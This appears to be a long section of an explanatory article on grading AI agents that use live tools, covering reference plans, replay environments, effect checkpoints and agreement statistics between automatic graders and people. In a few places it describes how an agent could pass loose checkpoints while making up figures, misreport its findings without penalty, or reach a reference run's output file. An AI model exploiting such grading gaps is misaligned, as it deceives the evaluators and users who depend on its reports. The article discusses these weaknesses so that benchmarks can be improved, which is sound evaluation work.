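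Besides tool calls, a plan may include code that computes or extracts values. In one hard task, a father wants to take his son to a basketball game 60 days from now and needs a list of every Airbnb property that costs $150 to $160 a night and is within a 12-minute walk of the arena. The plan gets today's date, computes the check-in and check-out dates in Python, searches Airbnb, and fetches the walking distances. More code then removes properties more than one kilometre away and writes the report, and the last step saves it. The plan recomputes the dates on each run, so the passing of time alone doesn't make it outdated.

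### A graded run of the Kubernetes task

The reference agent, which is GPT-4.1, receives the request, the plan and only the tools that the plan needs. Its instructions are to execute every step in order and add none. The tested agent starts at the same time with the request, a much larger pool of tools and a limit of 30 rounds. The Kubernetes plan has two steps:

| Step | Tool | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
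| 1 | GitHub issue search | Open issues in kubernetes/kubernetes, no pull requests, newest first, five per page, page one |
| 2 | File writer | The file name k8s_issues_report.md, and a list with titles and links |

On Tuesday this plan returns Tuesday's issues, so nobody has to update Monday's list. An agent passes if it reaches the same list by another route, but fails if it returns a cached copy of Monday's list. The judge also marks the trajectory separately, but that mark doesn't affect whether the task counts as solved.

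Both runs write a file with the same name. A builder who copies this design should give each run its own folder, since otherwise the agent could overwrite or find the reference run's file.

### Success rates and average scores

The judge, also GPT-4.1, gives the result a mark *s* from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the agent's output conveys the same information as the reference, and a 4 means that it is mostly correct with small omissions or inaccuracies. A program converts the mark to a score:

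score = (*s* − 1) / 4

The average score is the mean over all tasks, and the success rate is the share of tasks with a 5. An agent that scored 4 on every task would have an average score of 75% and a success rate of zero. An agent that scored 5 on half the tasks and 1 on the rest would have 50% on both.

The published results are from 2025. The table shows seven of the 21 model configurations, where "thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before answering:

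| Model | Success rate | Average score | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.42% | 73.02% | 39.02% |
| o3 | 46.53% | 64.60% | 31.71% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 43.56% | 60.40% | 26.83% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (thinking) | 41.58% | 61.88% | 29.27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.64% | 55.94% | 17.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.89% | 22.48% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.91% | 27.48% | 4.88% |

Success rate and average score rank the two Claude models in opposite order. Sonnet solved 44 tasks and Opus 42, but Opus earned more partial credit on the tasks it failed, about 0.35 per task against 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini also swap places. The success rate is the better guide for a user who needs a complete result, while the average score is more informative for weak models that solve almost nothing.

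With 101 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a two-task difference between the Claude models means little. Results varied less between repeated runs. When Yin and colleagues ran six models three times each, the standard deviation of each model's success rate was below two points.

LiveMCPBench, a different benchmark with a similar name, has been much less stable. Its default grader has no reference result, and a language model writes new criteria for each task every time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of the same setup, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A fixed plan probably explains some of the difference in stability, but the agents and judges differed too.

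Models have improved a great deal since then, as their results on Bandi and colleagues' MCP-Atlas benchmark show, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

### Two searches a few minutes apart

Running the plan alongside the agent shortens the delay between the two readings but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that people open *r* new Kubernetes issues per day at random times, and that the two searches are *t* days apart. The chance that at least one new issue appears in between is

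P = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

With ten new issues a day, a list saved a day earlier is almost certain to be outdated. If the two searches are two minutes apart, the chance falls to about 1.4%, which is tolerable for most lists.

When a new issue does appear in between, the agent will probably fail. The judge's instructions allow for small changes in numbers, such as 6,900 views against 6,908 or a room price of $120 against $118, but they forbid excusing "material differences" on grounds of timing. A different issue in a list of five would probably count as material, and even a score of 4 is a failure.

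The delay also depends on the agent. The Kubernetes plan searches in its first step, but an agent may spend several rounds looking through its tools before searching. Slower agents are therefore more likely to get a false fail. A builder could run the plan once when the agent starts and again when it stops. If both runs give the same result, the data probably didn't change in between. If the results differ, the grader could accept either one or repeat the task.

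### When a fresh reference is wrong

A plan can return current data and still answer the wrong question. In one of the medium tasks, the user wants the first five YouTube search results for "AI-generated art tools", with the number of views per minute of video for each. The plan that Yin and colleagues print for this task searches for "AI art generator tutorial" instead. That search will generally return different videos, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked won't match the reference. Running the plan at the same time as the agent doesn't fix this, and neither does running it several times to check that its output is consistent.

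They also publish a failed run of this task, in which the agent did search for the user's phrase. They blame the failure on one figure, which the agent gave as about 82,000 views per minute instead of 81,833. That 0.2% error is well within the variation that the judge's instructions allow. If the evaluation used the printed plan, the agent more likely got a low mark because the reference listed other videos. The team may have used a corrected plan in the evaluation, in which case the example shows only how easy such a mistake is to miss.

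The basketball plan has weaknesses too. The user wants all qualifying properties, but the plan runs a single Airbnb search and fetches only the first page of results. If there are more pages, a thorough agent will find properties that the reference lacks. The report must also include facts about the team, such as its arena's capacity, but no step in the printed plan fetches them. They must come from unprinted code or from the reference agent's memory.

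These three printed plans are far too few to estimate an error rate for the benchmark. When Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same six models, no success rate moved by more than about two points, and human experts also agreed closely with the original judge. This agreement can't establish the error rate either, because even a careful judge will reach the wrong verdict when it compares an answer with a wrong reference.

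Audits of other benchmarks suggest that the problem can be serious. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) checked 945 tasks on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 360 of them (38%), the stored sequence of tool calls contradicted the request. Often the program that generated the tasks had put one value in the request and then drawn a new random value for the stored calls. In other cases it had ignored a condition such as "if it is in stock". Grading against the stored calls instead of calls derived from the request lowered measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

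That share can't be applied to LiveMCP-101, because people revised every plan. But logical errors can survive human review. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a task in τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, in which the user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but was marked wrong because the reference answer, $1,628, included the reservations the user had asked to cancel. The benchmark stored that figure as fixed text, but a reference plan that didn't exclude the cancelled flights would produce the same error on every run.

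A builder can catch many such errors by checking each parameter in a plan against the wording of the request, preferably with a reviewer who didn't write the plan.

### When a tool changes

Running a reference plan alongside the agent avoids stale answers, but the plan's stored tool calls can become outdated. If a server renames its search tool or adds a required parameter, the stored call no longer works, while the tested agent can read the new description and adjust. The agent may then have the right answer, but the grader has no valid reference to compare it with.

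Tools change often enough that a saved reference plan can stop working within months. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remotely hosted MCP servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. If a plan needs two such servers and both work at the start, it has a roughly even chance of running 12 weeks later ((52.0/72.7)² ≈ 0.51), assuming that servers fail independently and stay down. They also traced the release history of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn or replaced another 22.1%.

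Many of the modifications don't break a reference plan. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a train-ticket tool gains an optional minimum-price parameter, and a call that leaves it out should still run. And agents don't always adapt well to the changes. On altered versions of the servers, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A reference run that fails unnoticed is dangerous. If the Airbnb search returns an error and the reference agent reports no properties, the judge will mark down every agent that found some. A grader should therefore check the reference run for errors before comparing results, and leave the task ungraded until somebody repairs the plan.

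### Should a model or a program follow the plan?

Yin and colleagues write that a finished plan deterministically produces the reference output, but a language model still has to carry out the plan. The second step of the Kubernetes plan says only that the file should contain a list with titles and links, and GPT-4.1 writes the text. GPT-4.1 could attach a title to the wrong link, just as a tested agent could. Following a plan is much easier than devising one, but small error rates compound over many steps. A model that got 99% of steps right would complete a five-step plan correctly 95% of the time and a 15-step plan 86% of the time.

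GPT-4.1 is the reference agent, the judge and one of the tested models. It might gain an advantage if its answers resembled the reference in wording or typical mistakes. There is no sign that it favours itself as a judge, since the other two judges gave it the same or a slightly higher success rate. But those comparisons kept the same reference agent, so they can't show whether the reference gives GPT-4.1 an advantage.

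Later projects replace the reference agent with ordinary code. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 320 Chinese questions with a Python program that visits a website and extracts the current answer while the tested models are working. A coding agent writes the programs and compares their output with a screenshot of the page. The agent returned a program in 71% of attempts, and 96.3% of those programs passed a manual check, so about two attempts in three succeeded. The agent can also repair a program when a page changes, and its coding rules forbid programs that hide errors.

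One program can serve several questions. For example, Zhou and colleagues make a question about recent temperatures in Beijing harder by replacing "Beijing" with a description of a summit held there. The answer stays the same, so the program needs no changes, but any mistake in it affects every version.

*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) compares code with written instructions as ways to produce the reference answer. The work was done at Adobe, where agents answer questions about constantly changing customer data. The grader runs a reference function in parallel with the agent, then splits both results into single facts and matches them. In the alternative version, a language model followed written instructions for computing the answer. The model called the right service but set some parameters too specifically, which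 added facts to the reference that sometimes misled the judge.

The code version's verdicts had a Matthews correlation of 0.427 with expert verdicts on 53 cases, compared with 0.331 for the instructions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The code version also used 16% fewer tokens. But the published precision and recall imply that the grader matched the experts on only one more case with code than with instructions, 34 compared with 33, and that with code it passed 19 of the 28 runs that the experts failed. The study is also weak evidence about live recomputation, because the function in the worked example only retrieves and formats a stored specification.

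Code is still the better choice when the steps are fixed, because it does the same thing every time and is easy to inspect. It takes more expert effort to write, as Tamhane and colleagues acknowledge, and it will be wrong if its author overlooked part of the request. A model is more useful for steps that need judgment, such as choosing the right entry from a messy page.

Another way to keep the roles apart is to exclude the model that writes the plans from the test. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of map and geographic-data tasks, excludes Claude Fable 5, which writes its plans. The model may use the raw data and free-form Python to work out the right result, but the finished plan may call only the tools that the tested agents have. The software rejects any step that names another tool, so the reference doesn't depend on something the agents couldn't have done.

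### The cost of a second run, and what it leaves unequal

Each graded run needs its own reference run. For 21 configurations and 101 tasks, that adds 2,121 runs, or roughly 11,500 tool calls at an average of 5.4 calls per plan. Testing several agents at once against a shared reference run would reduce this number, but the agents would send many requests to the same services within minutes and could exceed their rate limits.

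The method also restricts tasks to those with one right answer, because the judge would mark down an agent that recommended a different but equally good backpack.

Even with fresh references, a task can be harder on one day than another. If Airbnb has three suitable properties on Monday and thirty on Friday, Friday's agent has more distances to check and more chances to leave something out. Kamiński and colleagues reject live scoring for their leaderboard partly for this reason. They also object to building tasks from an imposed plan, because the plan may not be executable. LiveMCP-101 largely avoids that problem by running its plans before using them, but it can't keep a task equally difficult from day to day.

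*MobilityBench* (2026), a route-planning benchmark, deals with the same problem in traffic and weather data. It runs each reference program once on the live map service and saves the responses. The tested agents receive those saved responses and have no access to the live service, so every agent sees the same roads in the same conditions.

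## Recording the environment and scoring what the agent did in it

Running a reference plan alongside the agent keeps the reference current, but agents tested on different days still face different data. A builder can instead keep the environment fixed by recording what live tools return and playing it back, using a language model to imitate the tools, or running private copies of the applications.

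Replay means answering an agent's tool calls from recorded results instead of the live service. For the Kubernetes task, the builder could record Monday's search and return the same result to every agent that runs it. The five newest issues would then always be A, B, C, D and E, and the stored list would stay correct. The difficulty is deciding what to do when an agent makes a call that nobody recorded.

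### Recorded and simulated responses

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, tested the public APIs behind the ToolBench benchmark and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. They put a server between the agent and the APIs, which handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for the same tool and arguments in a cache of about 165,000 earlier responses.
2. If the cache has no match, it tries the real API.
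3. If that fails, GPT-4 makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five recorded examples.
4. The server saves any new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same result.

The cache covered about 97% of calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, and 76% to 91% of calls from newer models. A cache therefore needs regular additions as agents change, or a growing share of responses will be simulated instead of recorded.

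Simulation made the scores more stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, success rates barely changed. But they require a simulated response only to be reasonable, so a request for today's temperature can return any plausible number. Such responses can test whether an agent chooses a suitable tool and reads the result correctly, but not whether its answer is true. A made-up temperature could also contradict a recorded forecast for the same city.

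A later version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), uses a small open model trained to imitate more than 7,400 APIs. Unlike GPT-4, an open model can't change without the builder's knowledge. On 158 new requests, agents scored about as well with this simulator as with the real APIs, but much lower with GPT-4o as the simulator.

The simulator's improvement over GPT-4o is much smaller for APIs that were not in its training data. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical to the real response, the simulator scored 89 to 94 for APIs in its training data, compared with 53 to 56 for GPT-4o. For successful calls to other APIs, the simulator scored 70 and GPT-4o scored 63. The simulator also leaves out connection failures, which agents have to handle in real use.

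### Private copies checked by scripts

A private copy of an application runs the real software, so it can respond to calls that nobody anticipated. It also lets agents edit databases or send emails without affecting anyone.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses outcome-based grading for 127 tasks in Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Before each run, software sets up a prepared starting state. After the agent finishes, a script inspects the result, and the software then resets everything.

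The scripts average about 210 lines, and an error in one could affect every agent's score. An expert therefore completes each task, then alters the result to test whether the script distinguishes success from failure. The team also rechecked every task that no model had solved. Each task took three to five hours of expert work.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications. In one task, the agent collects students' homework from emails, runs each Python file, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course-management system. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest file counts. Recreating a realistic inbox in Gmail would take hundreds of Google accounts, so Toolathlon uses an open-source mail server instead.

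Neither benchmark's environment is completely frozen. MCPMark's Notion and GitHub tasks use the official remote services, although the pages and repositories are prepared. Some Toolathlon grading scripts look up the correct answer when they run, such as NVIDIA's current shareholders or train times. Anyone comparing scores from different dates should check which parts of the environment could have changed.

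Scripts can also miss side effects. A script that compares only the grades in Canvas would pass an agent that entered the grades correctly and then emailed them to the whole class. A builder can reduce this risk by listing everything that changed between the starting and finished states, then checking for changes the task didn't call for.

### How DynamicMCPBench builds a task

Kamiński and colleagues automate most of this work. Their method starts with live servers and ends with replay:

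1. A language model reads the servers' tool descriptions and writes realistic user goals.
2. An explorer agent pursues a goal on the live servers while software records its trajectory.
3. If the run succeeds, a model from a different family turns it into a task. It rewrites the request without tool names and lists what any successful run must do.
4. A program checks the recorded run against this list and rejects the task if the run doesn't meet its own requirements.
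5. The tested agents attempt the task under replay.

The requirements, called effect checkpoints, are tool calls or values that any successful run has to produce. If several tools do the same job, a checkpoint can list them as interchangeable. It can also specify arguments, such as a particular file name.

A task may forbid certain actions, such as deleting a record, and a run fails if the agent performs one of them. It may also include a partial order, which fixes the sequence of two steps only when one depends on the other. For example, an agent has to find a record before updating it, but can look up two unrelated prices in either order.

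A run passes if it meets every checkpoint, follows the required order and avoids the forbidden actions. There is no partial credit. Each agent attempts a task three times, and the task counts as solved only if all three attempts pass.

### The Apple, Microsoft and Google example

In the published example, a user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request specifies the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer agent made 11 tool calls, and the second model reduced them to six checkpoints:

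| Checkpoint | What the run must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 | A call for ticker information on all three companies |
| 2 | A call for quarterly earnings |
| 3 | A call for one year of prices, with either of two tools |
| 4 | A call for a yearly balance sheet |
| 5 | A call for a yearly income statement |
| 6 | A final message with the words "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

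The task has no forbidden actions and no required order, so an agent can fetch the prices before the earnings or repeat a call without lowering its score.

The second, fourth and fifth checkpoints are looser than the request because they don't name a company. As printed, one call for Apple would satisfy each of them, so an agent could fetch Apple's earnings and accounts, make up the figures for Microsoft and Google, and still pass.

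They are also stricter in other ways, such as requiring yearly balance sheets and income statements, which the user didn't explicitly ask for. An agent that judged the companies' financial health from only the three items in the request would fail, even if its comparison was sound.

### Is it right to ignore the answer?

Kamiński and colleagues say they grade the effects of an agent's actions, never its final answer. They do this because stored answers go out of date, about a fifth of their own reference answers weren't fully correct, and grading against a fixed list of tools penalizes agents that take other valid routes.

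Scoring what the agent did makes most sense when the user wants something changed. If an agent has to create a calendar event, a successful call with the right date and title is strong evidence that it did. But 88% of the tasks only read data, so their "effects" are mostly lookups, and the user receives an answer. An agent could make all the right calls, swap Apple's and Microsoft's earnings in its answer, and still pass. Yin and colleagues found this "last-mile" failure in their LiveMCP-101 runs.

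The sixth checkpoint shows how hard it is to leave the answer out of the grading completely. It still checks the final message, but only for certain words. An answer with the earnings swapped would therefore pass, and a correct comparison that never used the word "fundamentals" would fail.

Replay also removes much of the reason for ignoring the agent's answer, because the correct answer to a factual question no longer changes once the data is frozen. The reference answers could still be wrong, but people can check and correct them. A builder could keep the checkpoints and add a few claims taken from the recorded results, such as each company's latest quarterly earnings. The grader would then check both the lookups and what the agent told the user.

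People confirmed about 95% of the passes they reviewed for one model, so misreporting may not have caused many false passes for that model. But agents trained against this grader would have little incentive to report their findings accurately.

### Results and repeated attempts

Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% and the weakest solved 7.2%, while 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The test included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini but none of the larger models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current agents would do.

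The success rate fell as tasks required longer chains of tool calls. Across all models, it was 39% for chains of one or two calls, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. Agents took a forbidden action in only 75 of the 8,496 runs where they could. Explicit ordering rules were rare, so the partial order had little effect on the scores.

Some failures came from the tasks themselves. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the recorded run didn't meet the task's checkpoints, because the team created those tasks before it began enforcing that requirement. Removing those tasks raised every model's score by about six points and didn't change the ranking.

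Requiring success on every attempt lowers the scores of all three benchmarks, as their best agents' published results show:

| Benchmark | Best agent | Average for one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark | GPT-5 | 52.6% | 33.9% (four attempts) |
| Toolathlon | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 20.4% (three attempts) |
| DynamicMCPBench | Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 51.2% (three attempts) |

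If Claude had a 38.6% chance of success on every Toolathlon task and its attempts were independent, it would pass all three attempts on only about 6% of tasks (0.386³). It actually did so on 20.4%, so it could do some tasks fairly reliably and others rarely or never.

A frozen environment makes this measure easier to interpret. Under replay, the same call gets the same result each time, so differences between attempts come from the agent. On live services, one failure in three attempts could instead come from a brief outage.

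### The cost of replay

During replay, an agent can use only approaches that the recording covers. The software returns a recorded result if the agent's call is similar enough to a recorded one. Otherwise it returns an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server.

This weakens the allowance for interchangeable tools. In the finance example, the recorded run got the prices with a tool named download, and the checkpoint also accepts get_price_history. An agent that chooses get_price_history will get an error, though, if the recording contains only the calls in the published example. Kamiński and colleagues confirm that replay accepts an alternative tool only if the reference run used it. But only 15.5% of the tool-call checkpoints list more than one tool.

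Dates can cause the same problem. The recorded call specifies "1y" of prices. If an agent instead calculates a start and end date, its request is equally sensible but may not match the recording. Telling agents to treat the recording date as today would at least keep their calculated dates consistent with the data.

The options for handling an unrecorded call each have a drawback:

| Response to an unrecorded call | Drawback |
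|---|---|
| Return an error | A valid new route can fail |
| Call the live service | The result depends on the date and may contradict the recording |
| Simulate a response | The result may be plausible but false |
| Run a private copy of the application | Someone has to obtain the software, fill it with data and maintain it |

Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can reject valid runs, and say readers should treat the scores as lower bounds on what agents can do. They chose replay because live scoring would make a result depend on the day of the test. Their software has a live mode that allows new routes, but the leaderboard doesn't use it.

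The scores are probably too low overall, but they aren't strict lower bounds, because a run that misreports its findings can still pass. More seriously, replay could affect the ranking, because it favours agents that work like the explorer and penalizes those that find other solutions. Kamiński and colleagues can't rule this out, because they checked the grader's strictness against people on only one model.

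A model's ranking seems to depend little on whether its own family generated some of the tasks. When the team removed each model's own-family tasks, the ranking was nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks generated by models from its own family and 46.4% of the rest. Familiar routes could explain that gap, but those tasks may also have been easier. Other models did worse on their own family's tasks, and the average difference was only 0.5 points. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't test whether an agent with unusual methods would rank higher on live servers.

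### What a frozen environment can't show

A frozen environment gives every agent the same conditions, which makes it better for detecting whether a new version is an improvement. A live environment also tests whether the agent can cope with outages, rate limits and changed pages. But some agents will meet more of these problems than others, so a single score can't show how much of the result was due to luck.

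An agent can therefore do well under replay and still fail after a server renames a tool. Replay also can't show whether an agent notices a price change between its search and its purchase, unless the builder has recorded such a change.

Builders can add change in a controlled way. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreates an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, with designs from different eras of the web. Some old pages put the search box at the bottom, while a newer version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same across versions, so the team can attribute differences in success to the interface.

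The small model Qwen3-VL 8B completed 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from screenshots with labelled elements. When it read the pages' HTML instead, the range was 20.4% to 27.8%. People completed about 97% of tasks in every version. On the live web, a redesign usually comes with new content, so it would be much harder to tell what had caused a drop in success.

The same approach works for tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) used mock servers with fixed responses and varied only how it divided the same functions into tools. Small models completed 16.4% more tasks with four tools than with eight to ten, and 33.6% more than with a single tool that did everything.

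These experiments cover only the changes their designers chose. TIMEWARP tests new layouts but not changing prices or failing services. A builder can add those to a recording, for example by returning a timeout on the first search or a higher price on the second. But the builder has to plan each change in advance, so a small live test is still worth running to find problems nobody anticipated.

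## Testing a grader against human graders

Any of these grading methods can produce false passes and false fails. To find out how many, a builder has people grade some of the same runs:

1. Sample runs from several agents, on both easy and hard tasks.
2. Have at least two people grade each run without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's.
3. Measure how often the people agree, then settle their disagreements.
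4. Compare the grader's verdicts with the settled ones.

The third step matters because how often people agree with each other limits what the comparison can show. If two careful people agree on only 70% of runs, the instructions are probably unclear, and no grader could match both of them on the other 30%.

### Choosing the runs

Testing a grader on runs from a single agent shows only how it handles that agent's behavior. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 931 runs by four smartphone agents on tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four people graded each run and discussed any disagreements until they agreed. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a smaller budget, so they drew 24 investment-banking tasks at random and split them between two agents.

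If an agent nearly always passes, a random sample will contain few failures. A builder can instead sample by the grader's verdict, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did with four positive, three negative and three borderline cases for each judge. The builder then needs to weight the results by how often each verdict occurs in the full set of runs.

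Suppose a grader passes 900 of 1,000 runs, and people check 50 of its passes and 50 of its fails. They reject 5 of the passes and would have accepted 20 of the fails. Each checked pass represents 18 runs, and each checked fail represents 2:

| | Good runs that the grader passed | Bad runs that the grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 45 of 65 (69%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| With weights | 810 of 850 (95%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

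Without the weights, the grader looks strict. In fact it is lenient and misses most of the failures.

The test runs should also be separate from any runs the builder used to improve the grader's prompt or rules, because a grader will usually do better on the runs used to improve it.

### Why people should grade blind

People who can see a verdict tend to accept it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested automatic labels for agent behaviour with a reviewer who could see the labels. For 67 of 90 trajectories, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in a single step. The labels for whether the answer was correct matched the human review in all 67 cases compared, but every one of those cases came from these single-step confirmations, so the perfect agreement is weak evidence that the labels were right.

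Rosset and colleagues measured how seeing their Universal Verifier's verdicts changed human graders' judgements. Annotators first practised on 10 runs with known answers. They then graded 106 runs blind, with two people on each run and a third to break ties. After they saw the verifier's verdicts and scores, their chance-corrected agreement with it on outcomes rose from 0.39 to 0.63. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after the verifier identified a problem they had missed.

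Some of that increase may come from people deferring to the grader, but some probably comes from people correcting real mistakes. A builder can use the blind verdicts to measure agreement and the second look to find errors in the human grades. The person who settles disagreements shouldn't know which verdict is the grader's, so that they don't favour it.

### Testing rule-following or correctness

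The result also depends on what the human graders see. Suppose a judge compares Tuesday's Kubernetes list with a reference saved on Monday, and fails an agent whose list is correct. People who see only the two lists will also fail the agent, so they will agree perfectly with the judge even though the grade is wrong.

Showing people only what the judge saw tests whether the judge follows its instructions as a person would. *Probing agent overeagerness* used this design, with an annotator who saw the conversation and the rubric. Some disagreements with the judge arose because the annotator ignored file edits that seemed unimportant, although the rubric counted any edit. Such disagreements can show where a rubric needs clearer wording.

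When human graders check the facts, comparing an automatic grader with them tests whether its verdict is correct. Dücker and colleagues had two practising bankers open the spreadsheets and presentations that the agents produced, whereas one of the automatic graders in their comparison saw only the trajectory. Checking the facts takes longer, but it can reveal a wrong reference or missing evidence. On live data, human graders need to use saved pages or check promptly, because changes in the data affect their verdicts too.

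The correctness test matters more if the score should show whether users got what they wanted. A builder can do both tests on the same runs by having a person give one verdict based on the judge's evidence and another after checking the facts. If the person agrees with the judge at first but not after checking, the problem is probably the evidence or the reference, not the judge's reasoning.

### What the agreement statistics measure

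No single statistic is reliable in every case. The table shows two invented sets of 100 runs with the same number of disagreements:

| | Mostly passes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Grader passes, human fails | 4 | 4 |
| Grader fails, human passes | 4 | 4 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
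| Human fails that the grader caught | 2 of 6 (33%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

**Raw agreement** is the share of runs on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. It can be high even for a poor grader when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the banking data, people judged 66.3% of the criteria to be met, so a grader that always answered "met" would reach 66.3% agreement.

**Cohen's κ** subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and the two graders pass shares *a* and *b* of the runs, then

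κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

In the first set, both graders pass 94% of runs, so chance alone would produce 89% agreement and κ is low. This drop in κ when one verdict is rare, called the kappa paradox, makes κ hard to compare between sets with different pass rates. The low value is still a useful warning here, because the grader missed four of the six failures.

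Researchers often call a κ of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch, the statisticians who proposed these labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

**Weighted κ** is for scores with several levels, such as 1 to 5, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With the common squared weights, a one-point difference has a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference has a penalty of 16. Weighted κ is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance. It can mislead when a one-point difference decides whether a task counts as a success. In LiveMCP-101, only a 5 counts as success, so a judge that often gives a 4 where people give a 5 could have a high weighted κ and a badly wrong success rate.

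**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this estimate can't exceed 0.5, so AC1 stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. In the first set it is 0.91 even though the grader misses most failures. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and κ values aren't comparable and that the Landis–Koch labels don't suit AC1.

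**Macro-F1** averages two scores, one for passes and one for fails. The score for passes is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of runs both graders pass, *FP* the number of false passes and *FN* the number of false fails. The score for fails replaces *TP* with the number of runs both graders fail. Macro-F1 gives the rarer verdict more influence than raw agreement does, but it still changes with the mix of passes and fails.

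**Sensitivity** is the share of human passes that the grader also passes, and **specificity** is the share of human fails that it also fails. Neither depends on what share of cases the humans passed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by the average of the two, called balanced accuracy, because two separate figures can leave it unclear which grader is better. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader scored higher on raw agreement and macro-F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

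Even balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a grader is prone to. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with the figures reversed, but the first passes many bad runs and the second fails many good ones.

### The 975 verdicts on DynamicMCPBench

Kamiński and colleagues published the full comparison for their effect-checkpoint grader. The annotators reviewed all 750 results of one model and produced 975 verdicts, so some results had more than one:

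| | Human pass | Human fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader pass | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Grader fail | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

The main statistics follow from these counts:

- Raw agreement is (488 + 231) / 975 = 73.7%.
- The grader passed 52.7% of the runs and the annotators passed 73.6%, so chance agreement is 0.527 × 0.736 + 0.473 × 0.264 = 0.513.
- κ is (0.737 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or about 0.46.
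- Sensitivity is 488/718, so the grader credited 68% of human passes.
- Specificity is 231/257, so it caught 90% of human fails.

The paper's abstract cites a "chance-corrected agreement of 0.76" as evidence that the grader is reliable. This figure measures how consistently the annotators agreed with each other about whether the grader was right, though it is easy to mistake for agreement between the grader and people. It rises when two annotators both say that the grader made a mistake. Agreement between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, calculated from the table with the same statistic (AC1), is only about 0.51.

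The 26 false passes are 10% of the runs that people failed and 5% of the runs that the grader passed. Kamiński and colleagues cite the 5% figure as evidence that "a wrong run is almost never scored correct", but the 10% figure is the one that measures how often wrong runs were scored correct. The 230 false fails are 32% of the runs that people passed and half of the runs that the grader failed, so a fail from this grader is only weak evidence that a person would reject the run.

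The 5% figure would also be higher for a weaker agent, because the grader would have many more failed runs to pass by mistake. If an agent succeeded on 20% of its runs and the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity, about 37% of the grader's passes would be false.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a grader's error rates are known, a builder can use them to estimate the true pass rate. An observed pass is either a good run that the grader credited or a bad run that it missed. If θ is the true pass rate, then

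observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

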